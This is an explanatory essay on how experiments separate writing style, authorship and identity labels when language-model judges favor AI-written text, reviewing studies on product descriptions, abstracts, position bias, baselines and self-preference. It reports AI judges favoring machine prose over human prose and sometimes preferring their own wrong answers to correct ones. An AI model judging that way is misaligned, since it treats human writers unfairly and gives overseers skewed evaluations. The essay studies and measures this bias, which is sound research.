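# How experiments separate writing style, true authorship and identity labels when AI systems favor AI

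## What has to be separated, and why it is hard

AI favoritism is the tendency of a language model to favor machine-made text, or machine partners, over human ones. It matters in practice because people now use models for a good deal of rating and choosing. For instance, Popov notes in *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) that editors at leading economics journals adopted an AI tool called Refine.ink to check manuscripts before publication. The model that rates, ranks or chooses is called the judge. A judge "favors" something only in the sense that it picks it more often or scores it higher.

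Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, took 109 products from an e-commerce site, each with a description written by a person. GPT-4 reduced each description to a list of features, and a model then wrote a new description using only the product's title and that list. The judge received both descriptions and had to recommend one. In an earlier version of the study, *AI AI Bias* (2024), the prompt described a client who wants a decision even if the products are "more or less functionally identical". GPT-4 chose the GPT-4 description 88 percent of the time.

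That figure does not explain itself. Several quite different causes would produce it, and most of them would call for different remedies.

### How a judge arrives at a verdict

A language model computes a probability for every possible next word fragment in a text. A program draws one fragment according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. A model's verdict is text generated this way. In the advertisement experiment, the judge first answered the request in free prose, and a separate query then fed that answer back with instructions to give the number of the chosen text. If the answer made no clear choice, Laurito and colleagues counted it as invalid and left it out of the ratio. GPT-3.5 produced 44 such answers in 220 product trials.

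Scores are simpler to collect. Popov sent judges a document and asked them to rate its writing quality from 0 to 10, to one decimal place, and to return only the number. The same request can return different numbers. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, 95 percent of single replies fell between 0.52 below and 0.72 above the average for that document and filename, and three values made up 76 percent of all its replies. A preference therefore has to be measured over many calls, as a share of choices or a mean score, because a single choice or score is almost worthless as evidence of one.

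### What could have tipped the choice

The model's advertisement may simply have been better, and that possibility deserves to be taken seriously. Quality here means how well a text serves its purpose by some standard other than the judge's own verdict, such as an answer key or the reactions of readers. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), human raters tended to prefer scientific passages that a model had improved over the originals, most clearly for clarity and excitement. They still preferred a substantial share of the originals, and they split over which versions seemed trustworthy and authentic.

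A judge may also prefer a text for its style, meaning its wording, phrasing, length and format, as opposed to its content. Length alone can distort a comparison. When Laurito and colleagues had models write abstracts for scientific papers, the results ran two to three times longer than the human ones until the prompt set a word limit. Format is also hard to isolate because it overlaps with quality. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of five model judges chose answers with markdown formatting (headings, bullets, bold type) 17 to 40 percentage points more often than human annotators did on the same pairs. The fifth judge, GPT-4o, roughly matched the humans, so its preference for formatting may reflect text that is easier to read. The comparison covered only 30 pairs, but it illustrates how the same preference can be a bias in one judge and fair judgment in another.

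A text can also reveal its author through things other than wording, such as the ideas it includes, their order and what it leaves out. Two detection studies are good evidence that such traces exist. *IdeaLens* (2026) reduced documents to outlines and paraphrased the outlines to remove wording that might reveal the author. Its classifier still separated the human documents from the AI ones. In *SlopShape* (2026), a classifier that used 176 structural features of commercial web posts scored 97.0 on the original posts and 96.1 after the researchers reworded every AI post, on a scale where 100 is perfect sorting. A classifier restricted to 27 style features fell only from 88.1 to 87.1, which suggests that the rewording also left most of the stylistic signal in place. Neither study shows that a judge responds to these traces. A classifier trained to find them can use cues that have no effect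 on a model asked to recommend a product.

Studies differ on which traces in a text count as style. *CoCoNUTS* (2025), which deals with AI-written peer reviews, includes the order of arguments, along with statistical regularities such as perplexity (how hard a text is for a given model to predict). *SlopShape* treats a post's structure as separate from its style. Someone who rewords every sentence but keeps the arguments in the same order has therefore replaced the style as *SlopShape* defines it, but only part of the style as *CoCoNUTS* defines it.

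A label is an explicit statement to the judge of who produced the text or who the partner is. It may be true, false or missing. The judge in the advertisement experiment received the texts without labels (a blind condition), so a label cannot explain the 88 percent. Labels might well matter in ordinary use, where texts arrive with bylines, disclosure notes and filenames.

Finally, the verdict may depend more on the judge than on either text. A judge that is bad at the task will answer by chance or from surface cues, and many judges habitually pick whichever text comes first (or second). *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) called this position bias and found it in all three judges it examined; *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) reports that it persists in judges that handle images as well as text. Laurito and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, which keeps the habit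 from creating a false preference but can still leave a real one hidden. Suppose a judge picks the first text 80 percent of the time regardless of content, and in the remaining cases picks the model's text 90 percent of the time. Because the order is swapped, half of the habitual choices land on the model's text, so the observed rate is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58, and a 90 percent preference looks like a 58 percent one. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalyzed Laurito and colleagues' data and found that, in the runs that recorded position, order alone decided a median of 40 percent of the items.

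Żatuchin's reanalysis also tests for self-preference, a narrower bias than AI favoritism, in which a judge favors its own outputs over those of other models or humans. After subtracting how attractive each model's text was to all the judges and how far each judge leaned toward model text in general, Żatuchin found a premium of 1.9 percentage points for a judge's own text, with an interval from −0.8 to 4.6. By contrast, every judge preferred GPT-4's product descriptions, choosing them 77 to 95 percent of the time. Żatuchin runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and declares the interest; the counts behind the analysis are public. On this evidence, the preference in the advertisement case appears to be a taste that the models share.

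### How authorship reaches the judge

True authorship is who or what actually produced the text, whatever the judge's prompt claims. The author shapes the content, the style and the quality of the text, and these, together with the label and anything else in the prompt, produce the verdict:

> author → content, style, quality, other traces → verdict
>
> label, surrounding context → verdict

Who wrote a text can affect an AI judge's verdict only through the text itself, a label, or the context, such as a filename or a conversation history in which the text appears as the judge's own earlier answer. If a person and a model happened to write the same advertisement, letter for letter, and an experimenter placed each copy in the same prompt, the judge would receive identical input and compute the same probabilities.

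An "effect of authorship net of style" can only be the effect of whatever traces of the author remain in the text once the experimenter holds style fixed. How much remains depends on which features the experimenter fixes. If these are wording and length, the remaining traces include the choice and order of ideas. Fixing those too leaves fewer traces, and if every feature is fixed, the two texts are identical and authorship can have no effect. Two experiments that control different features therefore measure the effects of different traces, even if both teams call the result "authorship".

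Quality is a little awkward to separate out because it comes from both the content and the style. Changing only the style may change the quality too, since a clearer sentence is usually a better one.

The effect of a factor, in the sense that matters here, is a comparison of the same item with only that factor changed. Write V(c, s, t, ℓ) for a judge's average verdict on a text with content c, style s, other traces t and label ℓ. The effect of moving from human to model style is

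V(c, s_model, t, ℓ) − V(c, s_human, t, ℓ),

averaged over many items. Someone who collects a pile of human texts and a pile of model texts and compares their scores gets something else:

V(c_model, s_model, t_model, ℓ) − V(c_human, s_human, t_human, ℓ).

Comparing a pile of human texts with a pile of AI texts changes content, style, true authorship and quality all at once. The advertisement experiment keeps content roughly constant, because both texts describe the same product and the model worked from the person's facts. This assumes that GPT-4's feature list lost nothing important and that the writing model added nothing. But style, true authorship and quality still change together.

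A counterfactual design tries to produce the missing version of each item, changed in only one respect. A factorial design tests every combination of two or more manipulated factors, so the experimenter can measure the effect of each factor at each level of the others.

### The hiring experiments

Economists ran into the same difficulty when they studied discrimination in hiring. Surveys show large gaps between White and African American workers in the United States, but employers observe far more about an applicant than a survey records. Bertrand and Mullainathan argue in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004) that two workers who look alike to the researcher may therefore look quite different to the employer. Similarly, a judge reads every word of a text, while the researcher measures only a few features, and correcting for those leaves the rest uncontrolled.

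Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 fictitious resumes. They randomly assigned each resume a distinctively White name (Emily Walsh, Greg Baker) or a distinctively African American one (Lakisha Washington, Jamal Jones). Resumes with White names received callbacks 9.65 percent of the time, compared with 6.45 percent for those with African American names. The same resume went out sometimes under one kind of name and sometimes under the other, so only the name could account for the gap. In *Evidence of ethnic discrimination in the Swedish labor market using experimental data*, Carlsson and Rooth (2007) sent out applications with identical skills under Swedish- or Middle Eastern-sounding names, and the Swedish names received fifty percent more callbacks. Laurito and colleagues say they modeled their own study on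 the Swedish one.

The American experiment was also factorial, because Bertrand and Mullainathan crossed the names with the quality of the resume. A better resume raised the callback rate by 2.29 percentage points for White names and by 0.51 points for African American names. The difference between those gains, 1.78 points, is the interaction: the amount by which the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. Interactions are expensive to measure. With roughly 1,200 resumes in each of the four cells, chance alone would typically move that 1.78 by about 1.6 points in either direction, so these four rates cannot exclude an interaction of zero, although the plain gap between the names is beyond serious doubt. (The authors' regressions on individual credentials do point the same way as the interaction.)

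Bertrand and Mullainathan concede that they assigned names, not race, and that a name may also suggest social class. In a street survey in Chicago, they asked thirty people per name which race they associated with it, and dropped names that people did not reliably associate with the intended race, such as Maurice and Jerome. They then used birth certificates to look up how much schooling the mothers of babies with each name had. If class were driving the result, names with better-educated mothers should have drawn more callbacks within each racial group, and they did not. Tests like these, called manipulation checks, show whether the intended change happened and whether anything else changed with it.

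The same method works for labels with almost no change. Popov gave three recent models identical documents, changing only the author's name in the filename, and the scores they gave changed, though the direction varied with the judge and the document.

Style is harder to change on its own than a name. An experimenter can replace the name on a resume without touching any other line, but changing the style means rewriting the whole text, and the rewrite may drop a fact, sharpen a vague claim or correct a mistake. Leaving the label off doesn't solve the problem either. Bertrand and Mullainathan mention an earlier study of orchestras that moved to blind auditions, where the panel hears the music but knows nothing about the player. A judge who reads unlabeled text still sees the prose, which carries traces of its author.

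Rewriting a text adds traces of its own. *IdeaLens* measured how close its paraphrases were in meaning to the originals. Each outline scored 0.93 against its own paraphrase and 0.39 against the outline of another document of the same kind, so by this measure the paraphrases kept the content. But Pangram 4, a detector of AI-written text, classified almost all the paraphrased human outlines as AI. If a judge preferred such a paraphrase to the human original, it might be rewarding clearer prose or machine prose, and no check on content could show which.

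## Setting a baseline before calling a preference a bias

GPT-4 chose GPT-4's product descriptions 88 percent of the time. Fifty percent is the right baseline only if the two descriptions of each product are equally good. Suppose the model writes the better description for 70 products out of 100. A perfect judge would choose the model's text 70 times, so a judge that chose it 55 times would be undervaluing machine text, even though it chose that text more than half the time.

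So an experimenter has to decide first how often an unbiased judge would choose the machine's text:

> bias = observed rate − rate expected without bias

The observed rate is easy to measure. Estimating the expected rate requires a judgment of quality from a source other than the verdict being tested. Researchers have used human raters, answer keys, other models, and the same judge's treatment of a comparable text by a different model. Each source gives a different baseline to subtract from the observed rate, so two teams can measure the same judge competently and still disagree about whether it is biased.

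### Human raters

Laurito and colleagues used people as the baseline. Their numbers differ between the 2024 manuscript and the article published in July 2025. The manuscript covers the products and 100 scientific papers, with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as the writers. The article adds 250 film plot summaries from Wikipedia and uses five models as both writers and judges: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B. Newer models have since replaced all five, so the rates below are not estimates for current judges.

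For the papers, the writing model wrote a new abstract from the full text, with the original abstract removed. For the films, it received only the title and year, so it had to rely on what it had learned about the film in training. Two summaries of a film can therefore differ in content as well as style, which the product experiment was designed to avoid.

The judge then chose which paper to include in a literature review or which film to buy. As with the products, each prompt asked about the item, not the text, so a judge that recommended one of two descriptions of the same product was treating the prose as evidence about the product. The preference did not depend on sales language either. In the manuscript, one writing prompt asked for a description that would attract buyers, and the resulting descriptions were overstated. When a plainer prompt dropped that request, GPT-4 still chose GPT-4's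 text 87 percent of the time.

For the baseline, research assistants hired through an online job board chose between the same pairs without knowing who wrote each text, and they could say they had no preference. According to the published article, there were 13 assistants, six for each kind of material. The model texts they saw were all by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The percentages below are the share of choices that went to the model's text.

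| Writer | Material | GPT-4 as judge, 2024 | People, 2024 | Model judges, 2025 | People, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Products | 88 | 28 | 89 | 36 |
| GPT-4 | Abstracts | 77 | 60 | 78 | 61 |
| GPT-4 | Films | – | – | 70 | 58 |
| GPT-3.5 | Products | 62 | 29 | 66 | 29 |
| GPT-3.5 | Abstracts | 60 | 46 | 60 | 49 |
| GPT-3.5 | Films | – | – | 56 | 57 |

In the manuscript, Laurito and colleagues called the case for bias clear for products and inconclusive for abstracts. People mostly rejected GPT-4's product descriptions, so GPT-4 was drawn to something that people didn't see as a sign of a better product. The researchers acknowledged that models might be "superhuman" shoppers who notice merits that people miss, but they thought a bias peculiar to models was more likely. People did prefer GPT-4's abstracts, so GPT-4 may simply write better abstracts than scientists do. A reader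 can also reasonably infer something about a paper from how its abstract is written, whereas the style of an advertisement tells a buyer very little about the product.

The published article reaches a firmer conclusion from almost the same abstract figures. It now defines bias as how much more often models choose AI-written text than people do, whether people choose it more or less than half the time. By that definition, the bias is 17 points for abstracts, 12 points for film summaries written by GPT-4 and zero for those written by GPT-3.5, which people chose about as often as the models did. The definition depends on the article's stated assumption that any legitimate reason to prefer the AI's prose would also sway people, so the human rate is an upper limit on what quality can explain.

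Counting undecided answers can change the gap between human and AI preferences. The manuscript's 60 percent human rate for abstracts is 167 choices out of 279, and 24 of the 279 were "no preference". Excluding those, as the judges' rate does, would raise the human rate to 167 out of 255, or 65 percent, and shrink the gap to GPT-4's 77 percent from 17 points to about 12. The same change would raise the product figure only from 28 to 30 percent.

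The small number of raters is harder to fix afterwards. The manuscript lists 214 human choices on GPT-4's product descriptions. If those were independent, chance would account for about six points in either direction, and a gap of 60 points would be safe. But they came from a handful of people, each with habits of their own, and six different people might have split quite differently. That matters little for the products and a good deal for the abstracts and films. The question put to people also has to match the question put to the judge. According to the manuscript, the raters chose the description they preferred, while GPT-4 chose a product for a client. (According to the article, the raters chose the item.)

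In a letter to the journal, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, Yu (2025) objected that the human texts might be less polished, particularly if amateurs wrote them. Yu asked for expert-written human texts and some control for prose quality. In *Reply to Yu et al*, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) answered that sellers often hire professionals to write product descriptions and that scientists work hard on their abstracts. More importantly, they had asked people for their preferences because model prose might be better, and they counted as bias only the amount by which the models' preference for AI text exceeded people's. They agreed that larger and more varied groups of raters were needed.

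They also argued that the bias disappears by definition if a "better" description no longer has to work on human readers, because model prose then counts as more effective simply for persuading models. Even so, people who write their own advertisements would still lose out when models choose. They seem right to me about the consequences, but this doesn't settle whether the research assistants were a good standard.

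Human raters may have a bias of their own. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, a study of AI evaluation in global health, found that the odds of people giving a higher rating were 2.65 times as great for answers written by other people. When models rated answers from their own model family, the equivalent figure was 1.66 for Gemini and 1.23 for GPT-5. The study treats the human figure as bias, although better human answers would produce the same figure. If people do favor human prose, a human baseline underestimates how often a fair judge would prefer AI text, which makes a fair judge look biased toward AI.

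Experts are a stronger standard when there is a right way to do the job. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* compared open-weight judges with expert reviewers of German clinical text. The judges preferred model-written to human-written text, and replacing the expert panel with a judge reversed 41.7 percent of the pairwise winners (interval 26.9 to 58.4 percent). Narrowing that interval would take more expert time.

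### Order effects

The observed rate can be wrong too, mostly because of position bias. Let h be the share of pairs that a judge settles by habitually taking whichever text comes first, and let q be the share of the remaining pairs in which it chooses the model's text. An experimenter who shows each pair in both orders and averages will see

> observed rate = h/2 + (1 − h) × q

With h at 0.8 and q at 0.9, this gives the 58 percent in the earlier example. The strength of the habit, h, can be estimated by showing the judge every pair in both orders. The judge then picks the first text in a share f = h + (1 − h)/2 of its choices, so h = 2f − 1.

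In the published article, GPT-4 chose the first film 73.46 percent of the time, which makes h, the share of choices decided by position, about 0.47. Suppose a judge with that habit preferred GPT-4's film summaries 70 percent of the time, the article's figure for model judges. Its preference in the pairs it decided on content would be (0.70 − 0.235)/0.53, or about 88 percent, and the gap to the human rate of 58 percent would grow from 12 points to 30. This is only an illustration, because the 70 percent may not come from GPT-4 alone and the human raters may have had an unmeasured position habit.

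Position preference also changes with the material. GPT-4 chose the first abstract in only 47 percent of cases and Qwen2.5 72B in 40 percent, so Qwen leaned toward the second. Llama 3.1 70B chose the first product 73 percent of the time and the first abstract 58 percent. Experimenters therefore have to measure position preference separately for each judge and each kind of text.

Instead of averaging, experimenters can discard every pair on which the verdict changes when the order does. For the judge with the 80 percent habit, 20 pairs out of 100 remain, and the judge picks the model's text in 18 of them. This recovers the 90 percent exactly, but from only a fifth of the data, and probably not a random fifth. A pair is more likely to remain when the two texts differ enough to overcome the habit, so the remaining pairs may show a strong preference that the judge doesn't have in close calls.

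Which figure to report depends on how it will be used. Someone who plans to deploy the judge and show it each pair once, in random order, should expect the machine's text to win 58 percent of the time. The 90 percent figure is more useful for finding out whether the judge prefers machine text. A report can easily include both, along with the share of pairs that flipped.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, handle inconsistent verdicts another way. If the judge names a winner in one order and a tie in the other, they keep the winner. If it names a different winner in each order, they record a tie. Applied to the judge above, with its own texts as the machine texts, this rule gives a self-preference ratio of 18 percent, which looks like a bias against its own texts. But the ratio can't be compared with 50 percent, because ties stay in the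 denominator.

### Answer keys

When a task has a correct answer, that answer can serve as the standard instead of someone's taste. Chen and colleagues used 500 mathematics problems (MATH500), multiple-choice questions about facts (MMLU) and short programming tasks checked by running the code (MBPP+). Eleven judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, each compared their own answers with those of the same seven other models. To measure bias, Chen and colleagues kept only the questions on which exactly one of the two answers was right.

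Self-preference can be legitimate, when the judge prefers its own answer and the answer is right, or harmful, when it prefers its own wrong answer to a right one. Most of it turned out to be legitimate. When Qwen2.5 72B chose its own answer on the mathematics problems, that answer was right 96.57 percent of the time. Models that did better at a task also judged it better, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 across the three tasks. Counting only how often each judge chose its own answer would have made the best judges look the most biased, because they chose their own answers most often and were mostly right to do so.

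Stronger models made fewer mistakes, but when they were wrong and their opponent was right, they were more likely to prefer their own answer. This harmful self-preference clearly rose with model strength on mathematics and factual questions, but only weakly on code. Qwen2.5 72B, for example, preferred its own wrong answer to a correct one 86 percent of the time on mathematics and 73 percent on factual questions, while its overall self-preference ratios were 55 and 52 percent.

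An answer key can't provide a baseline for advertisements, abstracts or reviews, which are the cases that make AI favoritism worth worrying about. The method also drops every pair in which both answers are right, where style could influence the judge most. It would therefore show no bias in a judge that always chose the correct answer when only one was correct but always chose its own phrasing when both were.

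The 86 percent also has a possible explanation other than self-preference. A strong model gets a problem wrong only when the problem is hard for it, and a model that couldn't solve a problem will also struggle to recognize a correct solution, whoever wrote it. We would need to know how often Qwen2.5 72B chooses another model's wrong answer to the same problem before calling the 86 percent self-preference.

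### Neutral judges

For open-ended tasks, several teams have used models that aren't under test as graders. *Beyond the Surface*, by Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), is an early case. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) describe and reproduce its method in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* Three models (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3) vote on which of two answers is better, and the majority decides. A judge's expected rate is the share of its answers that this panel prefers. The panel members agreed moderately well, with kappas of 0.60 to 0.68, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

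Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to make the expected rate obvious by comparing only answers of equal quality. Twenty models each answered 100 questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote none of the answers, scored all 2,000 on a ten-point scale, and Yang and colleagues treated two answers as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Each model then compared its own answers with equal ones by other models, in both orders. A choice counted only if the model picked its own answer both times.

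For a baseline, each model also compared pairs of equal answers that other models had written. Yang and colleagues designated one answer in each pair as the target and recorded how often the judge picked it in both orders. The bias is the difference between the two rates:

> β = (rate of choosing its own answer in both orders) − (rate of choosing a designated answer by another model in both orders)

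LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, scored 0.741 − 0.434 = 0.307, the strongest self-preference in the group. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.193 − 0.422 = −0.229, so it picked its own answers much less often than the baseline. Eight models favored their own answers, nine disfavored them, and three scored close to zero. The group showed little self-preference on average, which is consistent with the small premium in Żatuchin's reanalysis.

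I don't think the subtraction removes general preferences for length or style and leaves pure self-preference, although Yang and colleagues argue that it does. By their definition, the pool of other models' answers includes every pair twice, once with each answer as the target. When the judge has a stable verdict on a pair, it picks the target in only one of the two cases. The baseline rate is therefore half the share of pairs with a stable verdict, regardless of what the judge prefers. If a judge prefers bulleted lists and also writes them, its own answers will win nearly every time while the baseline stays at or below 0.5. Its preference for a style then shows up as bias toward itself. The subtraction does correct for unstable verdicts.

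Even that correction is incomplete. Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.007 on both its own answers and the baseline, for a bias of about zero. That baseline means it gave the same verdict in both orders on only about 1.4 percent of pairs, so its near-zero bias shows only that it hardly ever responded to the answers. Yang and colleagues therefore also tested whether each model could tell a good answer from a poor one, using 100 pairs whose scores differed by at least 2.5 points. They disqualified as a judge any model that chose the better answer less than 80 percent of the time.

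That screen is worth copying because a judge that is too weak to compare the options can look unbiased. In Laurito and colleagues' manuscript, the smallest judge, Qwen1.5 4B, chose GPT-4's product descriptions 53 percent of the time, while the other seven judges chose them 83 to 95 percent of the time. Qwen's lower rate probably reflects limited ability rather than a lack of bias.

Grading by models is cheap but rough. Yang and colleagues spent $77.81 to score the 2,000 answers and estimated that human annotators would have cost $5,000 to $7,500. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differed by 0.54 points on average when they scored the same answer, more than twice the gap that Yang and colleagues treat as equal quality. As a check, three experts sorted 1,000 answers into groups of equal quality. Their sorting matched the automatic one on 79.8 percent of pairs, which is respectable because the pairs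 were deliberately difficult.

The more serious problem is that models outside the test can share the preferences of the models in it. If they all prefer machine prose, that shared preference becomes the neutral panel's standard of quality. This does little harm when testing self-preference, which is about whether a judge treats its own text differently from other machine text, but it makes the baseline unusable for testing AI favoritism. A panel of models would probably have agreed with GPT-4 about those product descriptions, so the expected rate would have come out close to the 88 percent that needed explaining.

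### Another model's equally bad answer

Roytburg and colleagues took up the question that the 86 percent left open. They begin by splitting bias into two parts. Let Acc be the share of questions on which the judge's own answer really is better than a reference answer by another model. Let LSP be the probability that the judge chooses its own answer when it deserves to win, and ILSP the probability that it chooses its own when it deserves to lose. The total self-preference is Acc × LSP + (1 − Acc) × ILSP. Subtracting Acc, the rate a perfect judge would produce, gives

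> bias = (1 − Acc) × ILSP − Acc × (1 − LSP)

A judge's net bias toward its own answers is its unearned credit, from choosing its answer when it is worse, minus its unrecognized merit, from rejecting its answer when it is better. Suppose a judge's answer is better on 80 percent of questions, and it chooses its own answer in 90 percent of those cases and 50 percent of the rest. It then chooses itself 82 percent of the time, only 2 percentage points more than it should. Those 2 points are 10 points of unearned credit minus 8 points of unrecognized merit, so a bias close to zero can hide many errors in both directions. Roytburg and colleagues count only unearned credit as self-preference, so they study the questions where the judge's own answer was worse.

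On those questions, they look for other models whose answers also lost to the same reference answer. The judge compares its own losing answer with the reference, and then compares the other model's losing answer with the same reference. Each comparison runs in both orders, and instead of counting verdicts, Roytburg and colleagues average the probability that the judge assigns to each choice. The self-preference effect is the difference:

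> surplus = P(judge picks its own losing answer) − P(judge picks another model's losing answer)

If the question is just too hard for the judge, it will make the same mistake about either losing answer, and the surplus of mistakes in favor of its own answer will be near zero. If it favors its own answer, the surplus will be positive. Where several other models gave a losing answer to the same question, the baseline is the average over all of them.

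They reran four earlier experiments with this baseline, including Chen and colleagues' answer-key study and the method from *Beyond the Surface*, for a total of 37,448 comparisons across nine datasets. Some of the results are below. The surplus and the rate for the judge's own answer come from their table, and the rate for other models' answers is the difference between the two.

| Judge | Task | Own losing answer (%) | Others' losing answers (%) | Surplus (points) | Questions lost |
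|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | Mathematics (MATH500) | 54.1 | 34.1 | 20.0 | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mathematics (MATH500) | 32.9 | 37.6 | −4.7 | 129 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Factual questions (MMLU) | 65.4 | 42.1 | 23.3 | 58 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Following instructions (AlpacaEval) | 43.5 | 20.6 | 22.9 | 324 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Following instructions (AlpacaEval) | 39.1 | 32.3 | 6.8 | 2,038 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries (XSum) | 47.2 | 70.0 | −22.8 | 104 |

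Qwen2.5 72B picked its own wrong solution over a correct one with a probability of 54.1 percent, but it also picked other models' wrong solutions with a probability of 34.1 percent. Most of what looked like self-preference was difficulty with the problem. The 20 points left over are a real difference, though they come from only 20 problems, and they ranged from 4.9 points to 38.8 depending on which model supplied the correct solution. (Chen and colleagues' 86 percent for the same judge on the same problems counts final verdicts and gives each opponent equal weight, so it isn't directly comparable with the 54.1.)

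Roytburg and colleagues report that the baseline accounts for 89.6 percent of the self-preference that the earlier studies had measured. That figure matches the plain average of the percentage reductions in their table, leaving out the summarization results. In that average, a judge with a negative surplus counts as a reduction of more than 100 percent, so Llama 3.2 3B's 167 percent reduction on factual questions offsets Llama 3.3 70B's 64 percent reduction on the same questions. By my count, 28 of the 54 combinations of judge and dataset in the table keep a surplus that is statistically significant at the 5 percent level, while 21 have a surplus of zero or less. It is more accurate to say that self-preference vanishes in about half of the cases and shrinks a great deal in the other half. The surpluses that remain are mostly those of the larger models, Qwen2.5 in particular.

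Another check fits the view that difficulty explains most of the effect. Roytburg and colleagues estimated each judge's uncertainty from how evenly it split its probability between the two answers. Judges were about as unsure when comparing their own losing answers as when comparing other models' (correlation 0.85). They also retested Chen and colleagues' claim that judges become less self-serving if they reason step by step before the verdict, and found no consistent pattern. When the judges reasoned first, Qwen2.5 7B's surplus on the factual questions fell from 10.3 points to −4.8, while Qwen2.5 14B's surplus on the mathematics problems rose from −2.8 to 18.4.

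Two answers count as matched if both lost to the same reference, but they may not be equally good, since one may have lost narrowly and the other badly. Roytburg and colleagues seem to have run into this problem when they reran an experiment by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng in which GPT-4 judged its own news summaries. They took the other losing summaries from three newer models, and GPT-4 chose those much more often than its own. GPT-4 may have been biased against its own summaries, but it seems likelier that the newer models' losing summaries were better.

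Roytburg and colleagues tried two stricter matching rules on the three tasks that have answer keys. One kept only answers that reached the same wrong result as the judge's, and the other used only the two models closest to the judge in overall accuracy. They conclude that their findings hold up, and the general picture does, but the size of the effect for a particular judge is much less stable. Llama 3.3 70B's average surplus was 4.4 points with all the losing answers, 13.5 with only those that made the same mistake, and 2.1 with the two closest models. For four of the eleven judges, the sign changed with the matching rule, though mostly between small values. Anyone who reports a surplus for one judge should probably report it under more than one rule.

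The open-ended tasks pose a further difficulty because models decided which answers had lost. GPT-5 graded the summaries. Roytburg and colleagues say that these labels may have biases of their own and that human labels would be better.

This baseline can also hide a general preference for AI text if the matched output comes from another model. A test on the product advertisements, for example, could use a human advertisement as the reference and another model's advertisement as the match for GPT-4's own. If GPT-4 favored all machine prose equally, it would choose both over the human text at the same high rate. The surplus would be zero, but the human seller would still lose nearly every time. To measure AI favoritism, the match has to be a human text of the same quality, which again raises the question of who decides what counts as the same quality.

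A surplus that remains after all of this still doesn't show that the judge recognizes its own work, because it may come from the characteristic style of the judge's answers. Roytburg and colleagues suggest this explanation for the factual questions, where most of the judges kept a significant surplus even though the task had an answer key. They suspect that training gave the judges a preference for certain ways of arguing, which also appeared in their answers. Matching answers on outcome can't separate that preference from a response to authorship, because the judge's own answer keeps its style.

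## Rewriting texts to change style and keep content

Matching texts on quality leaves their styles unchanged. To test whether a judge responds to style, an experimenter has to change the style while keeping the content, which in practice means rewriting the text. The full procedure has four steps.

1. For each item (a product, a scientific paper, a question), collect one text by a person and one by a model. The human texts should be old enough that no model helped to write them. Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, used web passages from a collection older than modern AI writing tools.
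2. Have a model rewrite the human text in model style and the model text in human style. This model should not be the judge, which might favor its own wording. It also shouldn't see the question that the judge will answer, or it could slip the answer into the text.
3. Check that each rewrite has the intended style, says the same thing as its source and is neither better nor worse.
4. Show all the versions to the judge without labels, and in both orders if it compares pairs.

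Each item then exists in four versions.

| Who wrote the source | In human style | In model style |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Human original | Human text, rewritten |
| A model | Model text, rewritten | Model original |

The difference across the top row is the effect of adding model style to a person's content, and the difference across the bottom row is the effect of removing it from a model's text. Style is the same within each column, so any difference there must come from something else that separates the authors, such as which ideas they chose. The advertisement experiment compared only the two originals, so its 88 percent figure combines all of these effects.

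The main advantage of rewriting is that, if the rewriter adds and drops nothing, a difference across a row can't come from the topic or from what the writer knew. In the film experiment, for example, the model's own summary could disagree with the human one about the plot, but a model's faithful rewrite of the human summary would not.

### Checking that only the style changed

No rewriter changes a text's style while preserving its content perfectly. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, a 2025 paper on training models to score answers, describes ideal counterfactual texts as intractable to produce and treats model rewrites as approximations.

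The instruction to the rewriter defines what the experiment means by style. A rewriter told only to "rewrite this text" can change its length, format and the order of its points. If the instruction holds all three fixed, the experiment tests a much narrower idea of style.

*RewardExplainer* (2026) checked its rewrites of 50 pairs of responses by having two models grade them from 1 to 10, according to whether each edit had added or removed the target feature and left the rest unchanged. It also had them grade untargeted edits, which is worth copying because it shows how high a rewrite scores just for being a light edit. But one of the two graders, GPT-5-mini, had also written the rewrites, so it was grading its own work.

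Experimenters can test rewritten program code more strictly than rewritten prose, because they can run the old and new versions and compare their output. With prose, people have to read both versions, and they will miss small changes that a judge may still respond to.

### The marks that rewriting leaves

A judge may score a rewritten human text higher than the original for reasons other than style. The model that rewrote the text probably also corrected the spelling and smoothed some awkward sentences. Comparing the two versions therefore measures the combined effect of the style change and the rewriter's other habitual changes.

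Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) developed a remedy in *RATE*, which measures how much a reward model's score depends on a given attribute, such as length or sentiment. A reward model gives each response a single number that stands in for human approval. They use a language model to rewrite the text twice, first changing the attribute and then changing it back, and compare the scores of the two rewrites. Both rewrites contain the traces that the language model leaves in text.

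To test the method, the researchers used whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not affect its reward score. They put typos into the reviews that started with a vowel. GPT-4o was told to change only the opening, but it also corrected the typos. These are the reward scores for two of the reviews.

| Review | Original | Rewrite | Rewrite of the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel, has typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 |
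| Starts with a consonant, no typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 |

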